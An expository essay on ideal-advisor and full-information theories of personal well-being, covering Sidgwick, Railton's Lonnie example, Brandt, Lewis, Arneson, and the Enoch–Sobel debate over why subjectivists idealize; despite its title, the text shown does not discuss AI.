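# Ideal-advisor theories of a person's good, and AI told to serve the idealized self

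## What does it mean to define a person's good by an idealized self?

An ideal-advisor theory is a philosophical account of what makes a life go well for the person who lives it. It holds that what is good for someone is whatever a fully informed and clear-thinking version of that person would want for them as they actually are. The advisor is a hypothetical figure that philosophers use to set a standard. Norlin (1995), reviewing an article by the philosopher Connie Rosati, restates the question of what is good for me as the question of what my fully informed self would have me pursue.

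The idea took shape from John Stuart Mill's work in the 1860s through Peter Railton's in the 1980s. People seem to have a special say over their own good, yet they want things that turn out badly for them. The idea of an idealized self appeals to philosophers because it lets them accept both claims.

### What "good for a person" means

Philosophers call a person's good well-being, welfare, prudential value or personal good, and mostly use the terms interchangeably. They mean what is good for someone in itself, rather than what is good as a means to other things, such as money. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Well-Being* emphasizes the word "for". The serenity of a Vermeer painting is a kind of goodness, but it is not good for the painting. A gift to charity may be morally good, and good for the people it reaches, but whether it is good for the giver is an open question.

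In *Methods of Ethics*, the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick distinguished more finely between a person's own good, what is good overall, and what is right. My own ultimate good is what I would desire if my desires were in harmony with reason and I had only my own existence to consider. What is good overall is what I would desire if I cared equally about all existence. To call an act right is also to tell someone to do it. So a daughter who gives up her career to nurse a parent may do what is right and make the world better, yet still have a worse life herself.

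G. E. Moore argued in 1903 that "good for me" adds nothing to "good". On his view, if I say that pleasure is my good, I can mean only that the pleasure is good, or that it is good that I have it. The encyclopedia replies that Moore assumed what he set out to prove, that plain "good" is enough for every judgement of value. That seems fair, and the theories below all assume that "good for" makes sense and needs explaining.

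Theories of a person's good usually fall into three families. Hedonists hold that a person's good is the greatest balance of pleasure over pain. Desire theorists hold that it is getting what they want. Objective-list theorists hold that certain things, such as knowledge or friendship, are good for people whether or not they enjoy or want them.

Ideal-advisor theories grew out of desire theories of a person's good. The versions most relevant here are forms of subjectivism, the view that things are good for a person because of that person's own attitudes. Sobel (2017), in *How to be a Subjectivist*, concedes that subjectivism would be a poor theory of morality, since what people are morally required to do does not seem to depend on what they care about. Subjectivism looks much better for matters of taste. If chocolate ice cream is better for me than vanilla, the reason seems to be simply that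 I like it more.

### Why actual desire is not enough

The simplest desire theory says that a person's good consists in getting what they actually want. It suited economists, who could infer preferences from choices without measuring pleasure. But the theory has more than one obvious problem.

Sobel describes someone who reaches for a glass of petrol and tonic, thinking it is a gin and tonic. Their desire rests on a false belief, and satisfying it would do them no good. The same can be true of desires about major life choices. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, imagines a woman desperate to marry her high-school sweetheart, unaware that the two are incompatible and the marriage is doomed.

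Even without a false belief, a person may also fail to want something that would be good for them because they don't know what it is like. Suppose I have never tasted pineapple and have no wish to, but would love it if I did. My indifference hardly shows that eating some would do nothing for me. The encyclopedia gives a larger example, a young man raised in a monastery from early childhood. He gets the chance to leave and work as a cook or a gardener, but he has no conception of either life and stays, though his life might have gone better outside.

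Philosophers address this problem by replacing a person's actual desires with the ones the person would have under improved conditions. They call this idealization. In a full-information account, the improved condition is knowing all the relevant facts, including what each possible life would be like.

That last clause requires a lot. Anyone who learns that the glass contains petrol will put it down, so one fact is enough in that case. But no list of facts about the chemistry of pineapple would make me want it. I would have to taste it or imagine the taste accurately. This is why the definitions that follow repeatedly refer to experience and imagination as well as correct belief.

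### From Mill to Railton

Mill argued in *Utilitarianism* (1863) that some pleasures are better than others in kind, not just in amount. He proposed that if all or almost all people who have experienced two pleasures clearly prefer one, leaving aside any feeling that they morally ought to, that one is more desirable. Where they disagree, the majority decides. Mill thus made informed preference the standard, but his test is not yet an ideal-advisor theory, because it concerns pleasures and relies on other people's judgment as much as one's own.

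Sidgwick defined a man's future good on the whole as what he would want now if he accurately foresaw and fully imagined all the consequences of every course open to him. He began from Thomas Hobbes's claim that a man calls whatever he desires good, but thought a more demanding test was needed. He objected that desire shows only apparent good, since the thing desired may disappoint when it comes. Prudent people also train themselves to stop wanting what they cannot have, such as perfect health or fine weather, without thinking it any less good. Never regretting a choice isn't enough to make it good either, because some choices change people until they no longer want anything better. Sidgwick thought a man who dies in that state, contented as a pig, is worse off for it.

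Sidgwick called the formula intelligible and admissible but did not quite adopt it. He pointed out that it defines good entirely in terms of actual or hypothetical facts, with no judgement of value, and said he preferred a version that includes a dictate of reason. Later writers mostly adopted the formula without his reservation.

In *A Theory of Justice*, first published in 1971, Rawls (1999) credited Sidgwick and applied the formula to whole plans of life. He first uses principles of rational choice to eliminate some plans. For example, if a trip to Paris would give me everything I want from Rome and more, and I can't do both, I should go to Paris. This leaves a group of plans, none of which is better than the others by these principles. The plan that determines a person's good is the one they would choose from this group with full knowledge of the facts and after careful thought about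 the consequences. Because the standard is only what the person would choose, someone may reach their real good by luck, without deliberating. Rawls does not blame a person who plans sensibly but misses it because they had poor information.

In 1979, Richard Brandt described the improvement as a psychological process, which he called cognitive psychotherapy. A person tests a desire by considering the relevant information repeatedly, vividly and at the right moment. In his view, a desire is rational if it survives this process, and if it fades, it depended on ignorance or on some accidental association.

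The economist John Harsanyi wanted a measure of individual welfare for utilitarian ethics. In a 1982 essay, he distinguished people's manifest preferences, which show in their behaviour, from their true ones. A person's true preferences are "the preferences he would have if he had all ...", reasoned with the greatest care and were in a fit state of mind to choose. Harsanyi defended this view by appealing to what he called preference autonomy, the principle that the final test of what is good or bad for someone can only be that person's own wants. Ten years later, in *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, he gave the example of a pneumonia patient who asks for medicine B, wrongly believing that it works better than A. The patient's actual preference is for B, but their informed preference is for A. Harsanyi admitted that informed preferences, unlike choices, cannot be observed directly.

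In *Facts and Values*, first published in 1986, Railton (2003) set aside moral and aesthetic value and asked what an individual's good consists in. He answered that it is what the person would want himself to want, or to pursue, if he considered his present situation with full and vivid knowledge of himself and his circumstances and made no errors of reasoning. This makes the informed self an advisor, because it now chooses on behalf of someone less informed. The point of this change depends on the detailed versions of the theory.

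### The ideal advisor and the ideal observer

The ideal advisor is different from the similar-sounding ideal observer, which appears in theories of what makes ethical statements true. In 1952 Roderick Firth proposed that an ethical statement is true if an ideal observer would react in a certain way to what the statement is about. Adam Smith and David Hume had held earlier versions of this view. A reference page hosted by EPFL, a Swiss university, lists the traits Firth required: the observer knows every non-moral fact, can perceive and imagine everything, has no personal stake, feels no distorting passion, is consistent, and is otherwise a normal human being.

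Firth's observer judges morality by one standard for everybody, while an ideal advisor judges one person's good, starting from that person's character. Two people's advisors will therefore usually recommend different things. Impartiality would defeat the purpose, because an advisor for someone who loves solitude should care about solitude, whatever a disinterested spectator might think of it.

Their verdicts can therefore conflict. Harsanyi accepted that sadism, envy and malice might remain among a person's true preferences. He excluded them from the sum that utilitarian morality is supposed to maximize, for the moral reason that goodwill towards one person cannot oblige anyone to help hurt another.

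### Does the verdict make something good, or reveal that it is?

Two philosophers can agree about everything a person's informed self would choose and still disagree about whether those choices determine what is good for her or are only evidence of it. Suppose a woman's informed self would want her to leave the law and teach. On one view, teaching is good for her because her informed self would want it. The verdict constitutes her good, so if her informed self had wanted something else, that would have been good for her instead. On the other view, teaching would be good for her anyway, and her informed self is well placed to notice this. The verdict then tracks her good, as evidence that may be excellent but could be wrong.

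The question is usually traced to Plato's *Euthyphro*, and Sobel puts it as whether things are valuable because we value them or rightly valued because they are valuable. Norlin compares constituting with a standard account of colour, on which a thing is yellow if it would look yellow to a certain kind of person under certain conditions. Tracking is more like measuring temperature, because bathwater has the temperature it does whether or not anyone measures it.

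Subjectivists need to say that the idealized self's desires constitute a person's good. Sobel insists that, for subjectivists, desire grounds a person's good, and that it is not enough for the two always to go together. An objective-list theorist could also consult an ideal advisor, as a guide to what is on the list.

A philosopher's answer is not always obvious. Piper, in *Brandt's Instrumentalism*, asks whether Mill's judges make a pleasure higher by choosing it, or choose it because experience has taught them to recognize that it is already higher. Piper reads Mill in the second way, and Mill's wording gives this some support. He defends the judges by asking what other means there could be of determining which of two pleasures is greater, which sounds like a question about evidence. Piper reads Brandt in the first way, as holding that a desire is rational just because it survives the process,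 whatever it is a desire for.

Piper thinks Brandt's account has a serious problem because it treats information as relevant only if it would change the desire. If a drinker who wants oblivion reads what alcohol does to the liver and the desire doesn't change, the medical facts are irrelevant by definition and the desire passes the test. Rawls's case of the grass-counter raises a milder form of the same difficulty. A brilliant mathematician who knows all her options wants above all to count the blades of grass on Harvard's lawns. If the verdict constitutes her good, then counting grass is the best life for her, whereas someone who thinks the verdict only tracks her good can say that she has made a mistake.

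A subjectivist cannot exclude such cases by requiring the advisor to want worthwhile things, because that would introduce a standard of worth that doesn't depend on anyone's desires. So Sobel asks for a procedural idealization, which corrects beliefs or removes incoherence without ruling out any object of desire in advance. He says this is not sufficient, because the procedure "whatever you want on Tuesdays" also rules nothing out. The procedure has to bring out what the person really cares about, and whether subjectivists are entitled to one that does is a separate dispute.

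The encyclopedia's entry also denies that a merely hypothetical desire can make something good for a person. If I would want something when informed but do not want it now, giving it to me satisfies no desire I have. A theory on which it benefits me anyway is an objective-list theory that uses desires to identify what is on the list. The pineapple example may survive this objection, because I do like pineapple once I taste it. The objection is stronger when the actual person would never come to want the thing.

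Luke Muehlhauser and the pseudonymous crazy88 argued in 2013 that a theory defining what is good for a person must give a clear and plausible answer in every case, while a method for finding out what is good for them can be useful even if it is only roughly accurate. If an informed self had no settled view on how two lives compare, a theory that defines the person's good by that self's views would leave the comparison undefined, but someone who consulted the informed self only as a guide would just lack one piece of evidence.

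## How does the advisor's verdict fix what is good for the actual person?

A philosopher who defines a person's good by an informed self has to specify what question that self is answering. Michael Smith, writing about reasons for action, distinguished two possibilities. On the example model, the person copies what the idealized self would want for itself in their position. On the advice model, the person follows what the idealized self wants the actual person to do. The two models often give the same answer, but they differ when the person's own limitations affect what would be good for them.

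### The trouble with copying

Suppose Anna wants to see a film tonight but doesn't know when it starts. She should look up the times. Her fully informed self already knows them, so it has no desire to look them up. If Anna's good consists in what her informed self would want for itself, looking up the times is not worth her while, even though she will probably miss the film if she doesn't.

Looking up film times is only a means, and a theory of a person's good is about ends, but some people love finding things out for its own sake. Railton (1986), in *Moral Realism*, notes that a fully informed person presumably wants no more information for himself, because there is none left to get. On the example model, then, learning could not be part of anybody's good, which seems absurd.

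Philosophers call this mistake the conditional fallacy, a name from a 1978 article by Robert Shope. People commit it when they define something by what would be true under a certain condition, but overlook that the condition would change that thing. The film times are useful to Anna only because she doesn't know them, so they would be of no use to an idealized Anna who does. Tubert (2016), in *Sound Advice and Internal Reasons*, describes the general problem as one about reasons people have only because they are not fully rational, such as reasons to seek information or become more rational.

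Tubert and Smith discuss reasons for action, a wider subject than a person's good, since someone may have reason to keep a promise even when doing so makes them much worse off. But the theories have the same structure, so the problem also arises for theories of a person's good.

In Smith's own case, adapted from one by Gary Watson, a squash player has just lost humiliatingly and is so angry that she wants to hit her opponent in the face with her racquet. Her fully rational self would want to walk over and shake the opponent's hand. If the actual player walked over, she would be unable to stop herself from hitting her opponent. An advisor who knew how angry she was would want her to leave the court and calm down. Smith and Philip Pettit concluded that on the advice model she has no reason at all to walk over.

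The squash player may know how angry she is. She lacks self-control rather than information, so the example model fails here for a different reason than it did with the film times. Overton (1996), reviewing Smith's paper, explains that a better self stays calm in situations that are tense for the actual person, who may then be unable to do what the better self would do.

A defender of the example model could add the anger to the situation and ask what the rational self would do if it too were about to lose its temper. This helps only up to a point, because someone about to lose control is not fully rational. Adding more of the player's actual state makes the idealized self less idealized.

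Changes of taste also cause trouble, and Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, shows how hard they are for a full-information theorist to avoid. To choose well between two films, a person needs to know how each would affect them, as well as knowing facts about the films and being able to understand them. Shemmer thinks only someone who has seen both films could know these effects. So the informed self must have had many experiences, and these may leave it with interests the actual person doesn't share. Shemmer imagines an uneducated labourer whose informed self has learned mathematics and come to enjoy proving difficult theorems. That self would like to spend the afternoon on a hard problem, but this has little to do with what would make the labourer's life go well.

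### The advice model as a formula

Railton calls the actual person A and the idealized one A-plus. A-plus has unlimited powers of thought and imagination. He knows all the facts about A's body, psychology, abilities, history and circumstances, as well as the relevant laws of nature, and he makes no mistakes in working out how to achieve his ends. Railton then asks what A-plus would want to want if he were to find himself in A's actual condition. The theory comes to this:

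> X is good for A if and only if A-plus would want A, in A's actual situation, to want X.

This gives the right results in the cases above. Anna's advisor knows the film times but also knows that Anna doesn't, and so wants her to want to look them up. A-plus has no use for more knowledge himself, but he may well want himself to want it if he were in A's place.

The formula contains two wants, the first held by A-plus and the second one that A has or should have. Railton set it up this way partly because he was interested in how far people's actual wants match what is good for them. By treating A-plus's views as a ranking, he could describe A's present wants as better or worse approximations to what is best for A. He could also distinguish *a* good for A, which has something in its favor, from *the* good for A, which is best on balance.

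However, the double want also causes a problem. Suppose a sedentary man would become much healthier if he were desperate to win the local marathon, because wanting to win would get him running every morning. He has no chance of winning, and winning would do nothing for him anyway. His advisor would want him to want to win, so the formula implies that winning is good for him, when only wanting to win is. Railton sometimes uses a looser wording, on which A-plus decides what A should want "or, more generally, to seek", but this doesn't help, since the man has to seek victory too. A better solution may be to ask what sort of life A-plus would want A to have, and to count A's wants as one part of that life.

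The formula also requires deciding which of A's desires belong to his "actual situation". An advisor who ignored them all would give advice that wasn't specific to A, while one who accepted them all would tell the man who wants to drink from the glass of petrol to drink it. Tubert separates desires that depend on other desires from those that don't. Someone who wants to take the number 5 bus because it goes to the beach should lose that desire on learning that it doesn't go there. But the desire for a day at the beach may not depend on any other desire, in which case there is no faulty reasoning behind it to correct. Tubert's advisor treats such independent desires as fixed circumstances, along with the person's abilities. So Irina's craving for pickles gives her a reason to eat some, while John, who has no such craving, probably has no such reason.

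An advisor can hold a desire fixed in this way without approving of it. The squash player's advisor takes her fury as given and plans around it. Still, Tubert's distinction makes a great deal depend on desires that nobody can criticize as mistaken, and some of those may be very strange.

The advice model avoids the conditional fallacy only as long as the person receiving the advice stays as they are. In *Internalism, Ideal Advisors and the Conditional Fallacy*, Hyun describes a Mrs. Prideful who would lose all her ordinary motivations, even to eat when hungry, if she realized that she was dealing with someone far more procedurally rational than herself. She presumably still has reason to eat, but a theory based on what she would want *after* meeting her advisor would miss this, for much the same reason that the example model missed the film times.

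Railton recognized a related difficulty, which is that A-plus may be psychologically unable to set aside his own current desires completely when he considers what to want in A's place. He compared this to the way that asking people about their preferences, or getting them to reflect on them, can change the preferences they express. He thought the difficulty called for caution about claims regarding people's interests but did not justify scepticism. Shemmer, however, objects that the model supplies no standard for adapting A-plus's desires to A.

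### Lonnie and the glass of milk

Railton's main example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels miserable in a foreign country. He wants to settle his stomach and craves something familiar, a tall glass of milk. Lonnie is homesick, but he is also dehydrated, a common problem for tourists that people often can't detect from how they feel. Milk is hard to digest, and drinking it would upset his stomach further and make the dehydration worse.

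Lonnie-Plus knows that Lonnie is dehydrated, and that plenty of clear liquids would quickly improve his condition and incidentally help with his homesickness. He also knows exactly how unpleasant Lonnie would find them, and what would happen if he stayed dehydrated. So Lonnie-Plus might well want that, if he were in Lonnie's position, he would want clear liquids rather than milk, or would at least drink them anyway. Clear liquids are therefore good for Lonnie, even though he has no wish to drink them.

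According to Railton, the facts that give Lonnie an interest in drinking clear liquids would also lead Lonnie-Plus to want him to want them. Railton denies that the liquids are good for Lonnie *because* Lonnie-Plus wants this. He explains his view by analogy with the sweetness of sugar, which depends on how the taster's senses work, the properties of sugar and the surrounding conditions. Railton calls such a set of underlying facts a reduction basis. Lonnie's craving for milk has one, and so does the verdict of Lonnie-Plus. The verdict's basis includes Lonnie's physical constitution, his present tastes and his ability to acquire new ones, the effects of different drinks, and which drinks he can get.

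Railton illustrates the order of explanation with radioactive decay. Suppose a perfectly informed physicist would assign a probability of one fifth to a sample of uranium decaying at a certain rate. The laws of physics and the state of the sample, not the physicist's judgement, make the probability one fifth, and they explain why the physicist would arrive at that figure.

So in Railton's version the advisor's verdict tracks the person's good, in the sense introduced earlier, and does not constitute it. This is a little surprising, because philosophers usually group the theory with subjectivism. It still belongs there because the facts in the reduction basis are largely facts about Lonnie himself. If his body and tastes were different, different things would be good for him, and Railton says that value of this kind exists only because human beings do.

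The comparison with uranium is imperfect, because a physicist can state the laws of decay without mentioning physicists, whereas Railton identifies the relevant facts about Lonnie as the ones Lonnie-Plus would use in deciding what to want. It is hard to see how else to identify them. In a footnote, Railton suggests that a general theory of how desires vary with beliefs might make the imaginary advisor unnecessary, because one could then work out a person's interests from that theory and the facts about the person. But he had no such theory, and without it the advisor seems to do more than report the answer.

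### Interests that are not a means to anything

Lonnie's example is persuasive partly because it is about means. Almost everybody wants to feel better, and given that aim, what to drink is a medical question. Zhuang (2025) argues in *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value* that the theory has much more difficulty with intrinsic interests, the things that are good for a person without serving any other interest.

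Zhuang's example is another miserable traveller, David, who feels like turning on the radio, though only boring news is on. He doesn't know about a music festival near his apartment. If listening to music is intrinsically good for David, his idealized self would want him to want to go. Zhuang considers three answers to the question of which facts about David make this so. If outside observers can't tell what the idealized David would want unless they already know what is good for David, the account is circular. If they can tell from David's present love of music, his good depends on his current state of mind, and so is not the independent fact that Railton was looking for. This answer also leaves out people who have never heard music but would love it. If they can tell because the *idealized* David would be a music fan, it is unclear why that should matter to the actual David, who may feel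 nothing when he hears music.

I don't think all three parts of this dilemma are equally serious for Railton, and the second looks weak. Railton uses "independence" to mean that a person's interests don't depend on whether anyone thinks the person has them. A man can love music without noticing it, so his love of music can be independent in this sense even though it is a fact about his mind. The third part also leaves out some of what the reduction basis includes, namely the actual person's ability to acquire new tastes. If David could never come to enjoy music, his advisor would know that and would have little reason to send him to the festival.

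The first part is harder to answer. Zhuang is right that the explanation runs out sooner for David than for Lonnie, although observers' ignorance about David doesn't by itself make the account circular, just as not knowing the chance of a decay doesn't make physics circular. We can say why clear liquids are better for Lonnie than milk, but for David we can only list facts about his hearing, his temperament and the festival's programme, and then say that someone who knew these facts would want him to want to go.

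### How wants drift towards interests

Railton was defending realism about value, so he had to define people's interests and also show that those interests help explain what happens to people. He compares Lonnie with Tad, a traveller in the same condition who wants clear liquids and drinks them. Tad soon perks up, while Lonnie remains listless. Both men did what they wanted, but Tad did better because his wants more closely matched his interests. Their beliefs about their interests can't explain the difference, because Lonnie would still feel ill even if he convinced himself that milk was just what he needed.

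People can also learn what is good for them without realizing it. Lonnie drinks the milk and feels worse. In town, he notices a familiar sign for 7-Up and buys a bottle, then another. A few hours later his mood is improving. He drinks more that night because the taste consoles him, and the next morning he feels much better. The next time he falls ill abroad, he looks for 7-Up, or if he can't find any, a local lime soda or even the mineral water he used to scorn. After enough trips, he wants clear liquids when he feels this way and has lost his taste for milk, even if he has never heard of dehydration.

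Railton calls this the wants/interests mechanism. It works by trial and error, since people tend to keep the wants that lead to satisfactory results. He thinks it extends beyond bodily needs. For example, an undergraduate who believes he is cut out for mathematics may take courses in both mathematics and philosophy and find he would rather be a philosopher, which in fact suits him better.

Railton's argument that the mechanism exists is mostly evolutionary. Humans act mainly on wants rather than instincts, and they would not have lasted long if experience had never brought their wants closer to their needs. He admits that the argument has a "breezy plausibility". He predicts from it that people are ordinarily better judges of their own interests than others are, that they get better at this with experience, and that they agree most about what is desirable in the areas of life where they are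 most alike. He did not test these predictions, and said only that their fit with widely held views may count in the theory's favour.

Railton recognized that the mechanism can correct a want only if frustrating the underlying interest leads, at least indirectly, to results the person finds unsatisfactory. Lonnie learns quickly because the milk makes him ill within hours. Someone in the wrong career may get no clear sign of it for decades, and Railton thinks people commonly live normal lives without ever recognizing some of their most fundamental interests. Culture lets people learn from lives other than their own, but it can also teach them to want things that are bad for them.

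### What Brandt, Lewis and Arneson ask instead

Other philosophers idealize the person in different ways. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* lists several conditions that writers on reasons have proposed, from having no relevant false beliefs, to being vividly aware of all the relevant facts, to being ideally virtuous. Subjectivists about a person's good can't require ideal virtue, because they need a procedural idealization. On welfare, *A defence of informed preference satisfaction theories of welfare* distinguishes theories based on actual, informed and ideal preferences, and argues that informed-preference theories are more plausible than their critics think.

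Railton acknowledged a debt to Brandt's work on rational desire, but suspected that Brandt would find much of Railton's theory wrong-headed. Unlike Railton's theory, Brandt's has no advisor. His cognitive psychotherapy idealizes only a person's exposure to the facts, so his test is closer to the example model and seems to share its weakness. If the facts that Anna confronts include tonight's film times, she will no longer want to look them up. But Brandt's test stays close to the person's existing desires and describes a change that someone could at least partly undergo. Nobody can become Lonnie-Plus, but a smoker can think hard about lung disease every time he reaches for a cigarette.

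David Lewis (2009), in *Dispositional theories of value*, first published in 1989, starts with a schema for value in general, on which a thing of the right kind is a value just in case we would tend to value it under ideal conditions. He took valuing something to be desiring to desire it, so an addict who craves a drug but wishes he didn't can desire the drug without valuing it. Conditions are ideal when we have the fullest possible imaginative acquaintance with the thing, which means imagining accurately and vividly what it would be like. Someone who has never tasted pineapple, for example, has trouble imagining its taste this way.

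Lewis's formula, like Railton's, contains two desires, but both belong to the same person. Someone who fully imagines a life of scholarship finds that he desires to desire it. In Railton's formula, A-plus desires that A desire something, so Railton can take account of the ways A falls short, while Lewis has no separate advisor to do this.

Richard Arneson (1989), in *Equality and Equal Opportunity for Welfare*, argues that egalitarians about justice should care whether people have equal opportunities for welfare. He measures welfare by how far a person's preferences are satisfied, weighted by their importance to that person. The preferences that count are the ones the person would have after thinking them over calmly and thoroughly, with all the relevant information and no mistakes in reasoning. Voorhoeve, in *Preference Change and Interpersonal Comparisons of Welfare*, quotes Arneson's description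 of the good as "an empty basket that is filled for each individual" by her own considered evaluations. Voorhoeve criticizes the account because people's preferences about what to prefer can themselves change.

Arneson deals with the actual person's limitations by splitting the deliberation into two stages. First-best preferences are those a person would form if they assumed that ideal deliberation could correct their actual preferences without effort or expense. Second-best preferences also take into account how strongly the person resists advice, how much effort and expense it would take to educate them out of this resistance, and how likely anyone is to do so in their lifetime. Arneson's example is a birthday present for someone with a fixed taste for cheap thrills. Reading Shelley would satisfy this person's first-best preference, but a friend who wants only to advance their welfare should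 probably buy them a bottle of jug wine.

The second stage serves much the same purpose as the advice model. The squash player's first-best preference might be to shake hands, and her second-best to leave the court. Arneson uses second-best preferences whenever the two differ, so the standard adjusts to what people are actually like. This seems right for choosing a birthday present, but less so for measuring how well someone's life is going, because the person's resistance to education then partly determines what counts as good for them.

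In a 1995 postscript, Arneson called his account objectivist because it holds that a person's actual beliefs, desires and values don't settle how well off they are, and that the person could be "dead wrong". Railton likewise speaks of objective interests. Both descriptions are compatible with subjectivism as defined earlier, as long as the improved attitudes are still the person's own.

### A person's own good and everything else they care about

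People care about many things besides themselves, and full information need not change this. A mother may want her children to flourish long after her death. If she wants this just as much after Brandt's cognitive psychotherapy, her desire is rational by his test, but it doesn't follow that her own life goes better if they do flourish. An account of her personal good would also need some way of selecting among the desires that survive the therapy.

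The same is true of Lewis's schema. Much depends on who "we" are. If "we" refers to a single person, the schema picks out what that person would value when fully acquainted with it. This could easily include justice, or the survival of a species the person will never see.

Railton's formula still allows A-plus to put other people's good ahead of A's, though it looks more promising because it is based on what A-plus would want in A's own situation. Suppose a daughter gives up her career to nurse a parent. Her informed self might admire the sacrifice and want her to want to make it. The formula then implies that nursing her parent is good for her, so we can't say that she did the right thing even though it was worse for her.

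Railton considered the opposite worry, that a person might have objective interests in cruel or vulgar things. He preferred to say that such things are morally or aesthetically bad, without denying that they could be good for somebody, since some people might be so constituted that they need unappealing things to flourish. This keeps a person's good separate from other people's opinion of it, but it doesn't separate what A-plus wants for A's sake from what he wants for someone else's.

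Arneson makes the separation explicit by counting only self-interested preferences, meaning what a person prefers for its own sake "insofar as she seeks her own advantage". He imagines two people in similar circumstances, one who zealously pursues her own welfare and one who devotes herself to saving the whales. The second ends up with less welfare, but Arneson doesn't fault her, because practical reason doesn't require people to devote their lives to their own advantage. One would want the same result for the daughter.

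But "advantage" is very close in meaning to "personal good", which is what the theory was supposed to explain. Sidgwick avoids the word by asking what someone would desire if they had only their own existence to consider. That is a strange question to ask about a devoted parent or friend, because many of their desires would make no sense if they considered nobody else. Arneson can perhaps accept some circularity. He needs a measure of welfare that respects people's own judgements, and most people can tell roughly which of their wants are for themselves. Circularity is a bigger problem for Railton, who hoped to reduce a person's good to natural facts. If he has to tell A-plus to consider only what is good for A, he has used the notion he was trying to reduce.

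## Why consult an idealized self at all?

Railton, Brandt, Lewis and Arneson disagree about how to improve a person and what to ask the improved version, but they all assume that subjectivists are entitled to consult it. David Enoch challenged this assumption in his 2005 article *Why Idealize?*. If a person's good depends on their own attitudes, the obvious attitudes to consult are the ones they actually have. Enoch argued that subjectivists can't justify consulting an idealized self instead without giving up subjectivism.

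Other critics had made similar objections. Arthur Ripstein thought philosophers could choose between idealizations only by checking their results, which requires an independent standard for what the results should be. Sobel considers Enoch's version of the objection the most fully developed and the most extreme, because Enoch denies that subjectivists have any reason to move away from actual desires.

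### The argument from the watch

Enoch begins with cases where idealizing obviously makes sense. Someone who tells the time by a watch has good reason to charge its battery and clean its mechanism. Someone judging by eye which of two people is taller has good reason to find a spot with a clear view. In both cases there is a right answer that doesn't depend on the watch or the eye, and the improvements make the person more likely to get it.

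Suppose that a watch's reading determined what time it was. If the hands pointed to ten past four, it would be ten past four, and if the battery then died, it would stay ten past four. Charging the battery might change the time, but it couldn't make the watch more accurate, because, as Enoch writes, "whatever the reading would be, that would be the right reading".

Subjectivists hold that a person's desires constitute her good, so an uninformed desire can't be mistaken about it. If they reply that informed desires are more reliable, they imply that some things are good for her whatever she desires and that her desires only track them, which subjectivists deny. They could go back to actual desires, but Enoch agrees with most idealizers that such a theory gets too many cases wrong, starting with the man who wants to drink a glass of petrol because he thinks it is gin. He concludes that subjectivists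 must choose between a theory they can motivate but that gives bad answers and a better one they can't motivate.

Showing that informed desires always match a person's good would not help subjectivists. Enoch points out that someone could believe people are always motivated by their reasons simply because their motives always track those reasons. The motives would then match the reasons perfectly without making anything a reason.

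Enoch's objection may be harder to apply to Railton than to the others, because Railton's Lonnie-Plus has something to be right about, namely the facts about Lonnie that make clear liquids good for him. But Railton relies on Lonnie-Plus to identify those facts, and Enoch can ask why Railton doesn't rely on Lonnie's own responses instead.

### The answers Enoch considers

Enoch goes through four reasons a subjectivist might give for idealizing. The appeal to reliability, which he calls the natural answer, fails for the reason just given.

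A subjectivist might say instead that idealizing is justified because it works. Enoch grants for the sake of argument that full-information accounts get every case right, but he doesn't think this is enough. An actual-desire theory could also get every case right by adding an exception for petrol, another for doomed marriages, and so on. Nobody would find that theory attractive, and Enoch suspects that idealizers have done the same thing more tidily. The comparison is a bit unfair, because a single requirement of accurate information deals with the petrol, the marriage and the pineapple. Philosophers usually count it in a theory's favour when one simple condition covers many cases.

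Lewis suggested a third reason for idealizing, that it matches what people already do. A couple wondering whether they would like living in the country might rent a cottage there in February, and they would trust their wishes more afterwards. Enoch accepts that people behave like this. But he thinks most people assume, perhaps without noticing, that some lives are better for them than others, whatever they happen to want. On his view, the couple rent the cottage to help them find out which life is better. Their assumption may be false, but Enoch thinks it explains the behaviour better than Lewis's theory does.

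Enoch concedes that his argument doesn't touch one answer, a revisionary one. A subjectivist can admit that ordinary thinking about value is confused and propose a replacement that keeps as much of it as possible. The replacement would preserve the habit of seeking better acquaintance with the options but drop the assumption that there are independent facts about which is best. Sobel notes that this is a large concession, since Brandt, Lewis and Railton all offered their theories in something like this spirit. Still, a revisionary theorist is recommending a new way to talk about a person's good, and someone who is happy with the old way may want to know what is wrong with it.

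*On the limits of idealized values* gives a further motive for idealizing. By separating what a person values now from what they would value under better conditions, a subjectivist can allow that people question what they should value, and sometimes get the answer wrong, without supposing that value is a brute feature of the world. This explains why a subjectivist would want some distance between the two, but it doesn't explain which conditions are better, since an arbitrary rule, such as counting only what people want on Tuesdays, would also create distance.

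### Sobel's tasting test

Sobel thinks Enoch overlooked the best reason for idealizing. He asks how an expert would find out which flavour of ice cream someone likes best. The expert might cleanse the taster's palate between samples, make sure the taster is equally hungry for each one, and vary the order so that a trace of toothpaste doesn't always spoil the same flavour. The test could even be double-blind, so that nobody involved knew which answer to hope for. Each step gives the taster a more accurate impression of the flavours, and none requires anyone to believe that one flavour is the correct one to prefer.

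This answers the argument from the watch by giving the improvements a different purpose. They help the person get independent facts right, but these are facts about what the options would be like, not how good they are. Sidgwick asked for someone with "a perfect forecast, emotional as well as intellectual" of getting what they want, and Sobel thinks all the information that later idealizers have asked for is meant to provide this. The forecast covers only plain facts about what an experience or a life would be like, and the person's response to those facts determines what is good for them.

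A subjectivist still needs a reason to prefer desires based on an accurate forecast. Sobel's reason is that desires based on an inaccurate one are, in a sense, not for the option at all. The woman who longs to marry her high-school sweetheart does want to marry him, but she wants the happy marriage she falsely imagines. If she learned what the marriage would be like and still wanted it, her desire would be for the actual marriage. People make the same distinction when they say, after a disappointment, that they didn't *really* want the thing.

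Sobel also defends idealizers against the charge of rigging the theory to get particular answers. Critics often complain that nobody could know much about what a fully informed person would want, and Sobel argues that someone who wanted particular answers would therefore hardly pick this theory. This argument is less convincing than the tasting test, because when a standard is hard to apply, a philosopher can easily assume that it agrees with what they already thought.

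Enoch had also argued that subjectivists start from a commitment to actual desires, because they want a person's good to suit the person as they are. Sobel replied that visitors to a town ask locals which restaurants are good, and that it would be weird to refuse to ask on the grounds that any desire formed from the answer would be alien. Enoch maintained in a rejoinder, *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*, that idealizers had still not met the challenge.

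### What the reply justifies

Sobel's argument works better for mistaken desires than for missing ones. We can sensibly say that the man reaching for the petrol doesn't really want what is in the glass. But we can't say that someone who has never tasted pineapple, and is indifferent to it, really wanted it all along. Sobel can reply that the indifference is no more trustworthy than the man's desire, since it isn't a response to what pineapple is like. That seems right, but it only gives a reason to ignore the indifference, and counting a desire the person has never had takes a further step.

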